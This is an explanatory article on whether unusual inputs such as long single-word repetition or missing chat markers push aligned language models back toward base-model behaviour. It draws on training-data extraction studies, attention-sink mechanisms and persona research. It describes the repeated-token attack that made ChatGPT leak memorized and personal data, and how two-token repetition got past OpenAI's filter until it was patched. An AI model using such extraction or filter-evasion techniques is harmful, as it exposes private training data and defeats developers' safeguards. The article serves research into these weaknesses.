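# Degenerate inputs that push aligned language models back toward base model behavior

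## Base models, post-training and what counts as reversion

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model that its developers have trained in two phases. In the first phase, the model learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The assistant behaves fairly dependably on ordinary messages, but some unusual inputs can make the model stop acting as the assistant. Examples include a single word repeated hundreds of times, text without the usual chat markers, and a context full of examples of one pattern. The output may then look like the base model's. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to cause this in ChatGPT, hoping to make it "fall back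 to its original language modeling objective." That description combines several claims, and checking any of them requires some knowledge of how the two phases work.

### Predicting the next token

A program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the language model computes an internal state for each token's position in each of several dozen layers. Each state can use information from earlier in the text but not from later (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The model uses the final layer's state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 steps.

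Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations. Developers run the model on a huge body of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, they maximize the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. This objective rewards helpfulness or truth only where helpful or true text is easier to predict.

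*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the scale of training in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released every stage and checkpoint of this model family. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage for long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about 47 days in total, while post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

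### What post-training adds

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three kinds of optimization. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the request so that only the response tokens count toward the loss. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't train the model to predict a user's words, although it does change the weights that predict them.

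Learning from feedback uses judgments of whole responses. People or another AI system compare two answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model then learns to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Lambert's third kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, the three stages used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts. Developers of reasoning models and coding agents have since greatly expanded the reinforcement learning stage, so Olmo 3's ratio of 47 days to 9 does not apply to every model.

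Post-training produces an assistant persona, a character with a recognizable manner and values that the model produces in its own turns. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* presents post-training as refining a character that the base model could already play, without changing the character's basic nature. The paper leaves open whether post-training also gives the model goals of its own beyond producing plausible text.

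The chat format uses special markers to separate the user's text from the model's, and the model relies on these markers as the cue to write as the assistant. Lambert illustrates the difference with a question about France.

| Input | What the model receives | A typical continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, to a base model | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy? |
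| Chat format, to a post-trained model | A marker that opens the user's turn, the same question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | The capital of France is Paris. |

A base model given a question may continue with more questions, because a web page that contains one such question often contains a list of them. In the chat format, the model answers instead, because its output follows the marker for the assistant's turn, where fine-tuning put the assistant's words. Users of a chat service cannot simply ask for raw continuation because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, the service always adds this marker before the model begins.

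Developers typically introduce these markers only in post-training. When Ettinger and colleagues added them earlier, during midtraining, the resulting base models kept emitting them. The score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, largely because the grading software could no longer parse the answers. With the same template in ordinary characters, the score fell only to 46. After post-training, models can depend on their chat format, and OpenAI warns that its open-weight gpt-oss models "will not work correctly" without theirs.

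### Measuring the distance between two models

The usual measure of how differently two models predict is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P(v) be the probability that the post-trained model gives to v as the next token, and B(v) the probability that its base model gives to v after the same preceding text. Then

KL(P ‖ B) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / B(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as P puts weight on tokens that B considers unlikely.

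Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens: "The", which starts an answer, and "What", which starts another question. Suppose also that after the question about France, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the post-trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208, or about 1.15. If, on an odd input, the base model again gives 0.2 and 0.8 but the post-trained model gives 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.122 − 0.093, or about 0.03, which means the post-trained model's predictions are almost the same as the base model's on that input.

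KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping P and B in the first example gives 1.36 instead of 1.15, because the average now follows the base model's probabilities. *Features as Rewards* (2026) handles this by computing the divergence from whichever model wrote the text under study. KL divergence also becomes infinite if B gives zero probability to a token that P uses, which happens when researchers can store only the most likely tokens. For that reason, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. In the first example it is 0.28.

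KL divergence is also used during training. In reinforcement learning from feedback, developers commonly maximize the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) concludes from this constraint that post-training redistributes probability within what the base model could already produce. This gives limited support to the view that post-training is shallow, because the experiments use toy tasks and the reference model in the standard recipe is the starting point of the reinforcement learning stage, which has usually already been fine-tuned.

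### Four meanings of going back

A degenerate input is one unlike ordinary use, such as long repetition, missing chat markers, an almost empty message or a context that holds one pattern over and over. The output may still be fluent. Reversion is a change in a post-trained model's output that brings it measurably closer to what its own base model would write. Testing for it means comparing the two models on the same input. Odd behavior alone is not enough, since a model far outside its training can fail in ways that resemble neither the assistant nor the base model.

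A small divergence between the aligned model and the base model does not always show reversion. After several hundred repetitions of a word, both models will probably give nearly all their probability to the same word again, so the divergence will be close to zero even though the aligned model has not reverted. The comparison has to include contexts where the two models' predictions ordinarily differ.

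Maczan (2026) uses a workable design in *As a Language Model*. The study ran the same prompts on eight base models of up to 9 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, under three conditions: the base model on plain text, the post-trained model on plain text, and the post-trained model in the chat format. Comparing the post-trained model with and without the format isolates the effect of the format, while comparing the two models on plain text isolates the effect of the changed weights.

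The design uses plain text because base models usually haven't been trained on chat markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given them. A harder obstacle is that some developers never release the base model, as with Qwen 3 32B, and outsiders can seldom run the base models behind commercial chatbots. Base models may also have been trained on assistant-like text. Olmo 3's midtraining data include example instructions and worked reasoning, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that developers may have trained recent base models on the output of other language models. A model that fully reverted to such a base could therefore still sound rather like an assistant.

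With the test in hand, four things that people lump together as "going back to the base model" come apart.

In the most literal sense of reversion, a post-trained model continues its input instead of answering it. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the Llama model, replies to the same words in two sentences. If a degenerate input made Tülu run on too, that would suggest reversion. Showing it would require giving the base model the same input and checking that both models drift into the same kinds of document about equally often, with low divergence between them throughout. A post-trained model can also continue a fragment because an assistant would do so, but that continuation tends to be cleaner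 and more purposeful than the base model's.

**Emitting memorized text.** Nasr and colleagues found that after ChatGPT broke off from a repetition task, its output was often nonsense, but a small fraction copied pretraining data word for word. Memorized text alone doesn't show reversion, because models can also reproduce their post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got open models to do this by giving them little more than the opening of the chat format. They matched passages by meaning, and their conservative estimate is that counting only near-exact character matches would have understated the amount of reproduced data by a factor of at least ten. A memorized passage therefore counts toward reversion only if it comes from pretraining and the base model emits such passages at a similar rate after the same input. Some passages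 may belong to both phases, since Olmo 3's midtraining mix, for example, contains fine-tuning data from Tülu 3.

A model that complies with a harmful request may have lost only the assistant's caution and kept everything else, including its polite, well-organized prose. Base models also sometimes refuse, so the evidence for reversion would be a refusal rate that matches the base model's on the same requests in the same form, with answers that read like the base model's. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) gave six base models and their post-trained versions identical plain-text input and measured how strongly the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every position separately, push toward refusal. The push was stronger in the post-trained model in all six pairs, so removing the chat format had not returned this signal to the base model's level, regardless of what the models went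 on to write.

When a post-trained model plays a pirate on request, it is following instructions. An unrequested change of character counts as reversion only if the new character also appears in the base model's output on the same input, and about as often. In Maczan's results on prompts that invite a model to talk about itself, post-trained models disclaimed feelings or abilities ("I'm just an AI") in 53% of responses with the chat format and 36% without it, compared with 12% for the base models. On this measure, dropping the format moves the model part of the way to its base. Claims of inner experience appeared in 1% of responses with the format, 15% without it and 5.5% from the base models. This is a change of voice rather than reversion, because the post-trained models without the format made these claims more often than their base models did.

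### A thin layer or a deeper change

The underlying question in these tests is whether post-training is a thin layer over an unchanged predictor or a deeper change that some inputs fail to engage. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training and found that only 2 of its 339 weight tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) were identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 291 were. The changes were small, however, and whole layers kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. Because a small change in the right place can have large effects, these measurements don't settle how much post-training changed the models' behavior.

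A "thin" change is not necessarily one in the network's late layers. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and found that post-training mostly changed how they turned internal information into an answer, while the information itself was available before and after. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage of training, joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another traced this seemingly superficial change to the early layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that a change in the late layers may work only when altered earlier layers prepare the state it depends on, so researchers should test it on top of the base model's early layers before calling it self-contained.

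If post-training is a thin layer, a degenerate input that gets past it should produce output that matches the base model on every comparison: the kind of text, the memorized passages, the refusals and the characters. If the change is deeper, the output may lose the assistant's manner and still differ from the base model's. Maczan measured models' internal states, averaged over a response, with the chat format and on plain text. The plain-text states lay 38% of the way from the base model's states to the chat-format states. Maczan treats this as supporting evidence only, because the average captures every difference between the conditions. Still, some effect of post-training remained without the chat format in all eight models.

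## Repeating one word until the model stops answering

The best-known degenerate input is a request to repeat one word forever. The model complies at first, but after a few hundred repetitions it often switches to unrelated text, such as gibberish, a fragment of a web page or company publicity. Researchers call this switch divergence (unrelated to KL divergence). In 2023, some of the text ChatGPT produced this way turned out to be its pretraining data, which looked like a clear case of reversion to base model behavior. Later work has explained much of why divergence happens, and the explanation fits poorly with reversion.

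### The 2023 experiment on ChatGPT

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so nobody outside the company can look up whether a given output is a copy. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* instead compared outputs with four large public training sets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma), which came to nine terabytes of text after the researchers removed duplicate documents. They searched this text with a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows. A computer can find any passage by repeatedly halving the range of the index it has to search, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

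An output counted as memorized if it shared a word-for-word run of at least 50 tokens, about 38 English words, with this corpus. To choose that length, the researchers looked for chance overlaps in news articles written after the training sets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded matches with little variety, such as runs of spaces or lists of numbers.

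The researchers first used ordinary prompts, giving each model random five-token snippets from Wikipedia to continue. Depending on the base model, between 0.03% and 1.4% of output tokens were part of a memorized passage. The rate was 0.02% over 50 million tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model they tested as ChatGPT, and 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. The chat model might have memorized less than the instruct model, or post-training might have made the memorized text harder to extract.

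The researchers recovered over 10,000 different memorized passages by prompting the chat model to repeat one word, using $200 worth of queries. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported 27,171 in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the later conference version of the study. The share of memorized tokens was roughly 3%, about 150 times the share under ordinary prompting. The longest passage was more than 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. More than 93% of the passages appeared only once, so the model was not repeating the same few passages. Of 15,000 outputs that the researchers labeled, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as an email signature with contact details.

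At a match rate of 3%, about 97 of every 100 tokens the model wrote matched nothing in the corpus, and this text was often nonsense. The corpus only approximates OpenAI's training data, so it misses some copies. When the researchers searched Google by hand for passages from 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, compared with 70 in the nine-terabyte corpus, but they still found nothing for more than two thirds of the outputs. Several other people noticed the behavior in the summer of 2023 and thought it was a malfunction. Nasr and colleagues thought so too at first, and only later realized that some of the text was training data.

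There is fairly good evidence that these passages come from pretraining. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave the instruct and chat models the opening of each, and checked whether they produced the last 50 tokens. The instruct model did so for 75% of the passages. OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so a passage that both had stored most likely came from their shared pretraining. The chat model completed only 3.5%, although it had produced all of them after a repetition prompt. Post-training had left the text in the weights but made it very hard to extract with ordinary prompts.

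Fully testing for reversion would require the base model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI never released. Nasr and colleagues use the instruct model as a stand-in and in places call it the base model, though it also went through post-training. The diverged chat model emitted memorized text about three times as often as the instruct model. But the two rates come from different inputs, so comparing them does not establish whether the chat model reverted.

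### Which words and which models

Only words that form a single token made the chat model break off into other text. Given a longer word, the model either kept repeating it or declined to go on. The researchers could track how the break developed in the instruct model, because OpenAI revealed that model's token probabilities but not the chat model's. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions. Among one-token words, the most productive yielded memorized text 164 times as often as the least productive, partly because it caused divergence more often and partly because more of the text that followed was memorized.

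The rule that only single repeated tokens work turned out to be too strict. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that covers the same experiments, makes the weaker claim that sequences of two or three tokens are less reliable. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two engineers at Dropbox, report that OpenAI began to reject prompts that repeated a single token too often around the time the study appeared, but that repeated two-token strings still got through. They used these strings to make GPT-3.5 reproduce parts of a software manual and GPT-4 reproduce a long excerpt from the Book of Genesis. They told OpenAI in late January 2024, and the company extended its filter within a week.

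Their evidence of memorization is weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. The four matching stretches of the manual ran to 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, so none of them alone would pass the 50-token test, and Genesis is among the most copied texts. Their evidence of divergence is solid and extends to GPT-4, on which Nasr and colleagues had no success with repetition, though fine-tuning did recover memorized text from it. OpenAI's remedy complicates later tests because it filters out the request before it reaches the model. A commercial service that no longer diverges may therefore still run a model that would.

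In 2023 Nasr and colleagues had tested several other production models and knew of none that their attack affected. For the 2025 version of the paper they also examined 12 open base models, and all of them diverged. The rates varied widely and did not follow size. The rate was 32% for OPT 1.3B and 85% for Pythia 1.4B, which have about the same number of parameters. Memorized text almost never followed, appearing in less than 0.05% of cases for two Pythia models and less than 0.14% for LLaMA 65B.

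A base model also stops repeating the word, although it has no assistant persona or post-training to lose. Divergence therefore cannot be the same thing as losing post-training, even if the two sometimes occur together. Its cause must be something that base models and post-trained models share.

Google has since run the test on its own Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens it then produced were copied from 23 documents. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the next generations, describes another 3,750 attempts, spread evenly over 125 single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash models about 69%. Memorized material made up about 0.2% of the diverged text, and much of it was boilerplate code or web content.

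The newer models thus diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro but leaked less, which is another sign that divergence and copying are separate events. When a Gemini model did not diverge, it had often refused to repeat anything or misunderstood the request. A divergence rate of 59% therefore depends on both how often a model begins the task and how often it breaks off once it has begun, so more refusals alone could lower the rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers content safety and dangerous capabilities but includes no repetition or memorization test, so it does not show whether the rates of divergence or leakage changed in the next generation.

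### How a transformer marks the first token

Nasr and colleagues guessed that a long repetition might act like an end-of-text token, resetting the model as if a new document had begun. During pretraining, developers usually pack several documents into one training example and put this token between them. The model learns to ignore whatever comes before the token, since the previous document doesn't help predict the next. They found some support for this guess in LLaMA 7B. As the repetitions accumulated, one part of the model's internal computation at the repeated word became increasingly similar to the same computation at the beginning-of-sequence token, which opens every input. This did not happen with ordinary text.

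Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this resemblance to particular neurons. Their explanation depends on how attention works. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the token at position i, a head computes a score s for every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights, and returns a weighted average of the vectors v that those positions supply:

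output at i = Σ αᵢⱼ · vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₘ),

where both sums run over positions from 1 to i.

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the head cannot switch off when the text contains nothing relevant to it. In trained models, the spare weight goes to the first token, whose vector adds little to the result. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Yona and colleagues cite earlier work that found models need attention sinks to write fluently.

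To use the first token as a sink, the model has to identify it, but the position encoding in Llama models does not mark position 1 directly. It rotates the vectors from which a head computes its scores, which conveys the distance between two tokens. Yona and colleagues found that the first layer of Llama 2 7B identifies the first token indirectly. Its heads give a token a low score for itself and higher scores for other tokens, so every token attends to its neighbors where it can. The first token has no earlier neighbors, and this kind of transformer cannot attend to later ones, so all the first token's attention weight falls on itself. This gives it an internal state so distinct that a single neuron can tell first tokens from all others.

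In the next layer, two neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to this state and add very large values to it. From then on, the first token's state is many times larger than an ordinary token's, and heads in later layers give it most of their attention.

### Why repeated tokens get the same mark

The first layer of Llama 2 detects a token that receives only its own vector through attention. Only the first token does so in ordinary text, but almost every copy comes close in a long run of one word. A copy late in the run attends to hundreds of earlier copies that all supply the same vector, so averaging them gives nearly what the word would have received by attending to itself alone.

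The sink neurons then respond to the copies as they would to a first token. Yona and colleagues found that the copies' internal states grew with the number of repetitions until they were about as large as the beginning-of-sequence token's. Later layers, which normally have one sink, now have hundreds, and attention that should go to the instruction goes to the repeated word.

The same pattern appeared in two base models and two post-trained models, though the number of repetitions needed to create a sink varied almost ninefold.

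| Model | Type | Repetitions needed | Layer with the sink neurons | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | Base | 450 | Third | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 1,000 | Second | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Post-trained | 1,200 | Second | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Post-trained | 4,000 | Second | 2 |

To test whether these neurons cause the large states, Yona and colleagues ablated the neurons by setting their output to zero. In Llama 2, this sharply reduced the states both at the beginning-of-sequence token and along runs of 1,200 repetitions, and results were similar in the other three models. The same mechanism therefore produces the large states at the real first token and at the repeated tokens.

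Full ablation would also remove the sink that the model needs, so Yona and colleagues propose a more selective patch. While the model processes a prompt, the patch reads the sink neuron's activity at the second token, where no sink should form, and copies that value to every later position. The first token keeps its sink, and no other token can acquire one. The patch also prevents new sinks while the model writes its answer. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed little. Changes for Llama 2 ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.0, and Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each benchmark. The largest change was a loss of 1.8 points for LLaMA 1 on a test of truthfulness.

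It is well established that the neurons create false sinks, while the claim that these sinks cause the model to diverge is plausible but less well supported. Yona and colleagues give examples of patched models handling repeated words better, but they don't report how often models diverge with and without the patch. In the ablation, they measured the size of internal states, not the text the model then wrote.

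The account of the first layer is also incomplete. The way Llama 2 identifies a first token did not carry over to the other models, which must do it differently. Even in Llama 2, some words never became sinks, however often they were repeated. Yona and colleagues also found that certain sequences of different tokens can activate the same neurons, so a filter that detects only exact repetition does not fix the underlying weakness.

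The mechanism suggests why repeating longer words has less effect. When a word consists of two tokens, each copy has a different token nearby to attend to, and the average no longer reduces to a single vector. That would explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stays steady on such words, but this is still a conjecture for OpenAI's models because outsiders cannot inspect their neurons.

### A theorem about endless repetition

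Behind the particular neurons lies a more general fact about transformers. Let Sₙ be a sequence of k prompt tokens followed by n copies of a token x, and let S* be the sequence that contains x once and nothing else. Yona and colleagues prove that as n grows, the final internal state at the last copy in Sₙ converges to the state of x in S*. For a transformer T,

‖T(Sₙ)ₙ₊ₖ − T(S*)₁‖ → 0 as n → ∞,

where the subscripts give the position in the sequence. In the limit, the model cannot tell the end of a long repetition from a single word standing alone. The proof requires that the model's method of encoding position affect only the attention scores, and only within fixed bounds, which holds for the models in the table and for most others in use.

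A single attention head illustrates the reason. Suppose that the prompt has 20 tokens and that the head strongly prefers them, giving each a score 2 higher than it gives each copy of the repeated word. Weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so one prompt token weighs as much as e², or about 7.4, copies. The prompt as a whole keeps the share

20e² / (20e² + n)

of the head's attention. After 100 repetitions the share is 60%. After 1,000 it is 13%, and after 10,000 it is 1.5%.

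A head could keep attending to the prompt for longer if it scored the prompt higher, but each tenfold increase in n requires another 2.3 points of advantage. Keeping 60% of the attention on the prompt after 10,000 repetitions would take an advantage of 6.6 instead of 2. Any given model's weights limit how far apart two scores can be, so enough repetitions will always outweigh the prompt.

The proof makes this precise, beginning with a single layer. For x alone, the attention average is simply the vector v that x supplies. For the last copy in Sₙ, it is v plus a correction from the prompt,

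Σ αⱼ · (vⱼ − v),

where the sum runs over the k prompt tokens. Each weight αⱼ is at most e^δ/n, where δ depends on the largest possible gap between scores. If r is the length of the longest vector that any token supplies, the correction cannot exceed 2rk·e^δ/n. The rest of the layer can magnify this difference only by a fixed factor, so the difference still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An argument by induction extends the result to any number of layers. Roughly, the late copies enter the second layer almost identical, and the early copies, which still carry traces of the prompt, make up an ever smaller share of the whole.

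With no prompt, k is zero and the correction in the bound vanishes for every n. The model then computes the same state after one copy of x as after a thousand, because the average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are. Only the tokens before the repetition, including the beginning-of-sequence token, distinguish it from a single word, and their influence fades along with that of the instruction to repeat. This may help explain the collapse that Nasr and colleagues saw after about 250 repetitions. Once the last copy resembles a lone word at the start of a text, the likely next token is whatever usually follows that word, which is seldom the same word again.

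Yona and colleagues checked that the effect appears at realistic lengths. In Llama 2, they compared the first layer's output for a single word with its output for the same word at the end of a short prefix and up to 500 repetitions. For all four words they tried, the difference shrank clearly long before the context was full. The theorem doesn't predict a breaking point. The factor e^δ can be very large, and whether a given model needs 450 repetitions or 4,000 has to be measured.

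### What remains when the prompt has faded

In the theorem, repetition changes only the input, and the weights of the model T stay fixed. The limit is what T itself writes after the bare token x. If T is post-trained, that is the post-trained model's output with no instruction or chat format in effect, which may differ from what the base model writes after x.

As the repetitions accumulate, the KL divergence between the post-trained model and its base approaches its value when both models receive x alone. Repetition therefore brings the two models closer only if they already agree more after x alone than in an ordinary conversation, and it can bring them no closer than that. Their agreement after x alone depends on what post-trained models write without the chat format. Maczan found that some effect of post-training remained on plain text in all eight models, which suggests that repetition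 would not close the gap completely.

Nasr and colleagues described their aim as making the model escape its alignment training. According to Yona and colleagues, the model loses track of the conversation, but the effects of the training remain in its weights. The difference matters to anyone using diverged text to learn what a base model is like, because the text comes from the post-trained model in an unusual situation.

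An experiment by Breitenbach and Wood shows something of both effects. They gave GPT-3.5 a prompt containing two unrelated questions, with 16,000 repetitions of a single word between them. The model ignored the first question, as expected from the averaging argument. It answered the second with a short, conventional sentence about being a good person, which it then repeated until it ran out of room. A base model might have added more questions instead, so the model does not seem to have returned completely to base model behavior. This is one example from one model, however, and the theorem covers only the state at the last copy of the word, so it does not apply to text that comes afterward.

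The limit in the theorem also differs slightly from the reset that Nasr and colleagues first proposed. Any document can follow an end-of-text token, whereas the text after a bare token x has to continue from x. The text they recovered seems closer to the second case. Words related to literature produced passages from novels and whole poems, and sexually explicit or violent material was more common when the repeated word was itself explicit. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the repeated word also stays in the context and can influence the topic in the usual way.

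### Why memorized text appears

None of this explains why a model that has lost its prompt should recite its training data. A text that starts with a single word can continue in many ways, and most of them are not copies of anything. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how attention sinks lead to memorized text, and their main example does little to clarify it. After 50 repetitions of a short word, the base model Pythia 12B wrote a paragraph on 3D printing that resembles a web page in its training data. The paragraph paraphrases the page without copying it, and a model could easily write such a general description without having memorized anything.

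In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 repetition prompts to the base model Llama 2 70B and recorded the entropy of its predictions at each step, which measures the model's uncertainty. Entropy is the sum of −p · log₂ p over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the next token is certain and 10 bits when 1,024 tokens are equally likely. The model diverged on 78% of the prompts. Where memorized text appeared, a sustained spike in entropy came just before it. Nonsensical output sometimes followed a rise in entropy too, but usually a smaller or briefer one. Ko and colleagues conclude that the spike seems to be necessary for memorized text but is not sufficient.

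One possible explanation is that a very uncertain model picks its next words almost at random and occasionally produces the opening of a text it has memorized, after which each further word is easy to predict. The example that Ko and colleagues print fits this explanation, since the model recites the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd." But the explanation is untested, and it does not account for why the uncertainty arises after some words and not others.

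It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT leaked so much more than other models. Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on the same data many times. This is consistent with their measurements on smaller models, where they could recover a larger share of the training set if the model had passed over it more often. But the amount a model has memorized can't fully explain the difference. Under ordinary prompting, LLaMA 65B emitted memorized text at nearly the same rate as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (0.79% of tokens against 0.85%), yet it emitted hardly any after a repetition prompt.

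Nasr and colleagues got their largest leak of training data by repetition from a post-trained model, while the base models they checked leaked almost none on the same kind of prompt. Post-training may have contributed to the leak, or the base model behind ChatGPT may have been unusually prone to reciting its training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same prompts on that base model, which only OpenAI has.

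## Text outside the chat format

With enough repetition, the model's representation of the end of a long input becomes close to that of a single word without context, so the chat format loses its influence along with the rest of the prompt. Anyone who controls the model's raw input can depart from the format more directly by omitting its markers, having the model write the user's turn, or changing one character of the format. Each method makes the model generate text of a kind that post-training covered little or not at all, and so tests how far the effects of post-training extend.

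### What post-training covers

According to Anthropic, essentially all post-training examples are dialogues between a user and an assistant, and the training adjusts the assistant's side. It therefore does not directly train the model to predict user messages, news articles or configuration files. But the model uses the same weights for all text, so changing them for the assistant's turns can also change its predictions for other kinds of text.

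A base model may not have learned what the chat markers mean. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes an extreme case, Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, whose internal vectors for the chat markers are all zeros because training on them starts only in post-training. When given a question in the chat format, this model can't identify where the user's turn ends, and it repeatedly writes the role labels as ordinary text.

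Anthropic's persona selection model is a hypothesis about what post-training does to a text predictor. To predict speeches, stories and forum threads, a base model has to learn to imitate many kinds of character. When it writes the assistant's turn, it therefore has something like a probability distribution over who the assistant might be, and each post-training example acts as evidence. If h is one hypothesis about the assistant's character, and y is the response that developers train the model to give to an input x, then

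P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h).

Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to a helpful expert and a bored forum poster, and that the expert would write a given training response with probability 0.02 and the poster with probability 0.001. One such response raises the expert's probability from 50% to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.8%.

Training does not literally apply this rule, and Anthropic considers the strict version, that fine-tuning is nothing more than such updating, somewhat too strong for the evidence. The looser version explains some odd results. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if the assistant lived in the nineteenth century. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds support by identifying a direction in models' internal states that separates the assistant from other characters. Still,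 the hypothesis can be made to fit many results after the fact. It also concerns the assistant's turns, and Anthropic allows that some inputs make a post-trained model write like a base model instead of any character.

### Continuing a document

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat format around it. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then produced several lines of settings, including a Python version number. Such settings appear in Jupyter notebooks, which are files that mix program code with text, and they would make sense if the request were stored in one. The model seems to have literally reverted to base model behavior, continuing the text instead of answering the request.

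Base model behavior can also appear inside the chat format. When a user's whole message was "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a program that sends requests to Anthropic's own service. Programmers write a word in curly braces to mark a gap that the program will fill in later. Anthropic's standard format labels the turns with the plain words "Human" and "Assistant", so a program that assembles such a dialogue contains the same characters as a real dialogue with this message in it. The model apparently took the input for code. The chat format thus seems to serve as evidence about the kind of document the model is continuing, and other evidence can outweigh it.

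Judging from experience, Anthropic reports that completions outside dialogues generally look very similar to a base model's, but for these two inputs it shows no base-model output next to Claude's. It also groups them with the text a model produces when repeated words make it diverge, and explains all three as the persona breaking down and the predictor taking over. For repeated words, the work on attention sinks supports a different explanation of why the model loses its task.

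*BehaviorBox* (2025) compares smaller models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), so a value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Llama-2-7B-Chat's perplexity was more than 4 points higher than its base model's, and a post-trained OLMo-7B's was nearly 3 points higher. If the post-trained models had fully reverted to base model behavior on these texts, the differences would have been zero.

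The gap varies with the kind of text. Of the 26 kinds of wording that distinguished the two Llama models, the chat model predicted 17 better, including many features of narrative style and web markup. The base model was better at predicting source attributions and archival formatting. Post-training was meant to shape the assistant's answers, but it also made the model better at predicting some kinds of writing and worse at predicting others.

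### The user's turn

The clearest evidence against full reversion comes from a coin-flip experiment. Anthropic wrote the beginning of a user's message that offered the assistant a harmless probability question if the coin landed heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the user reported the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

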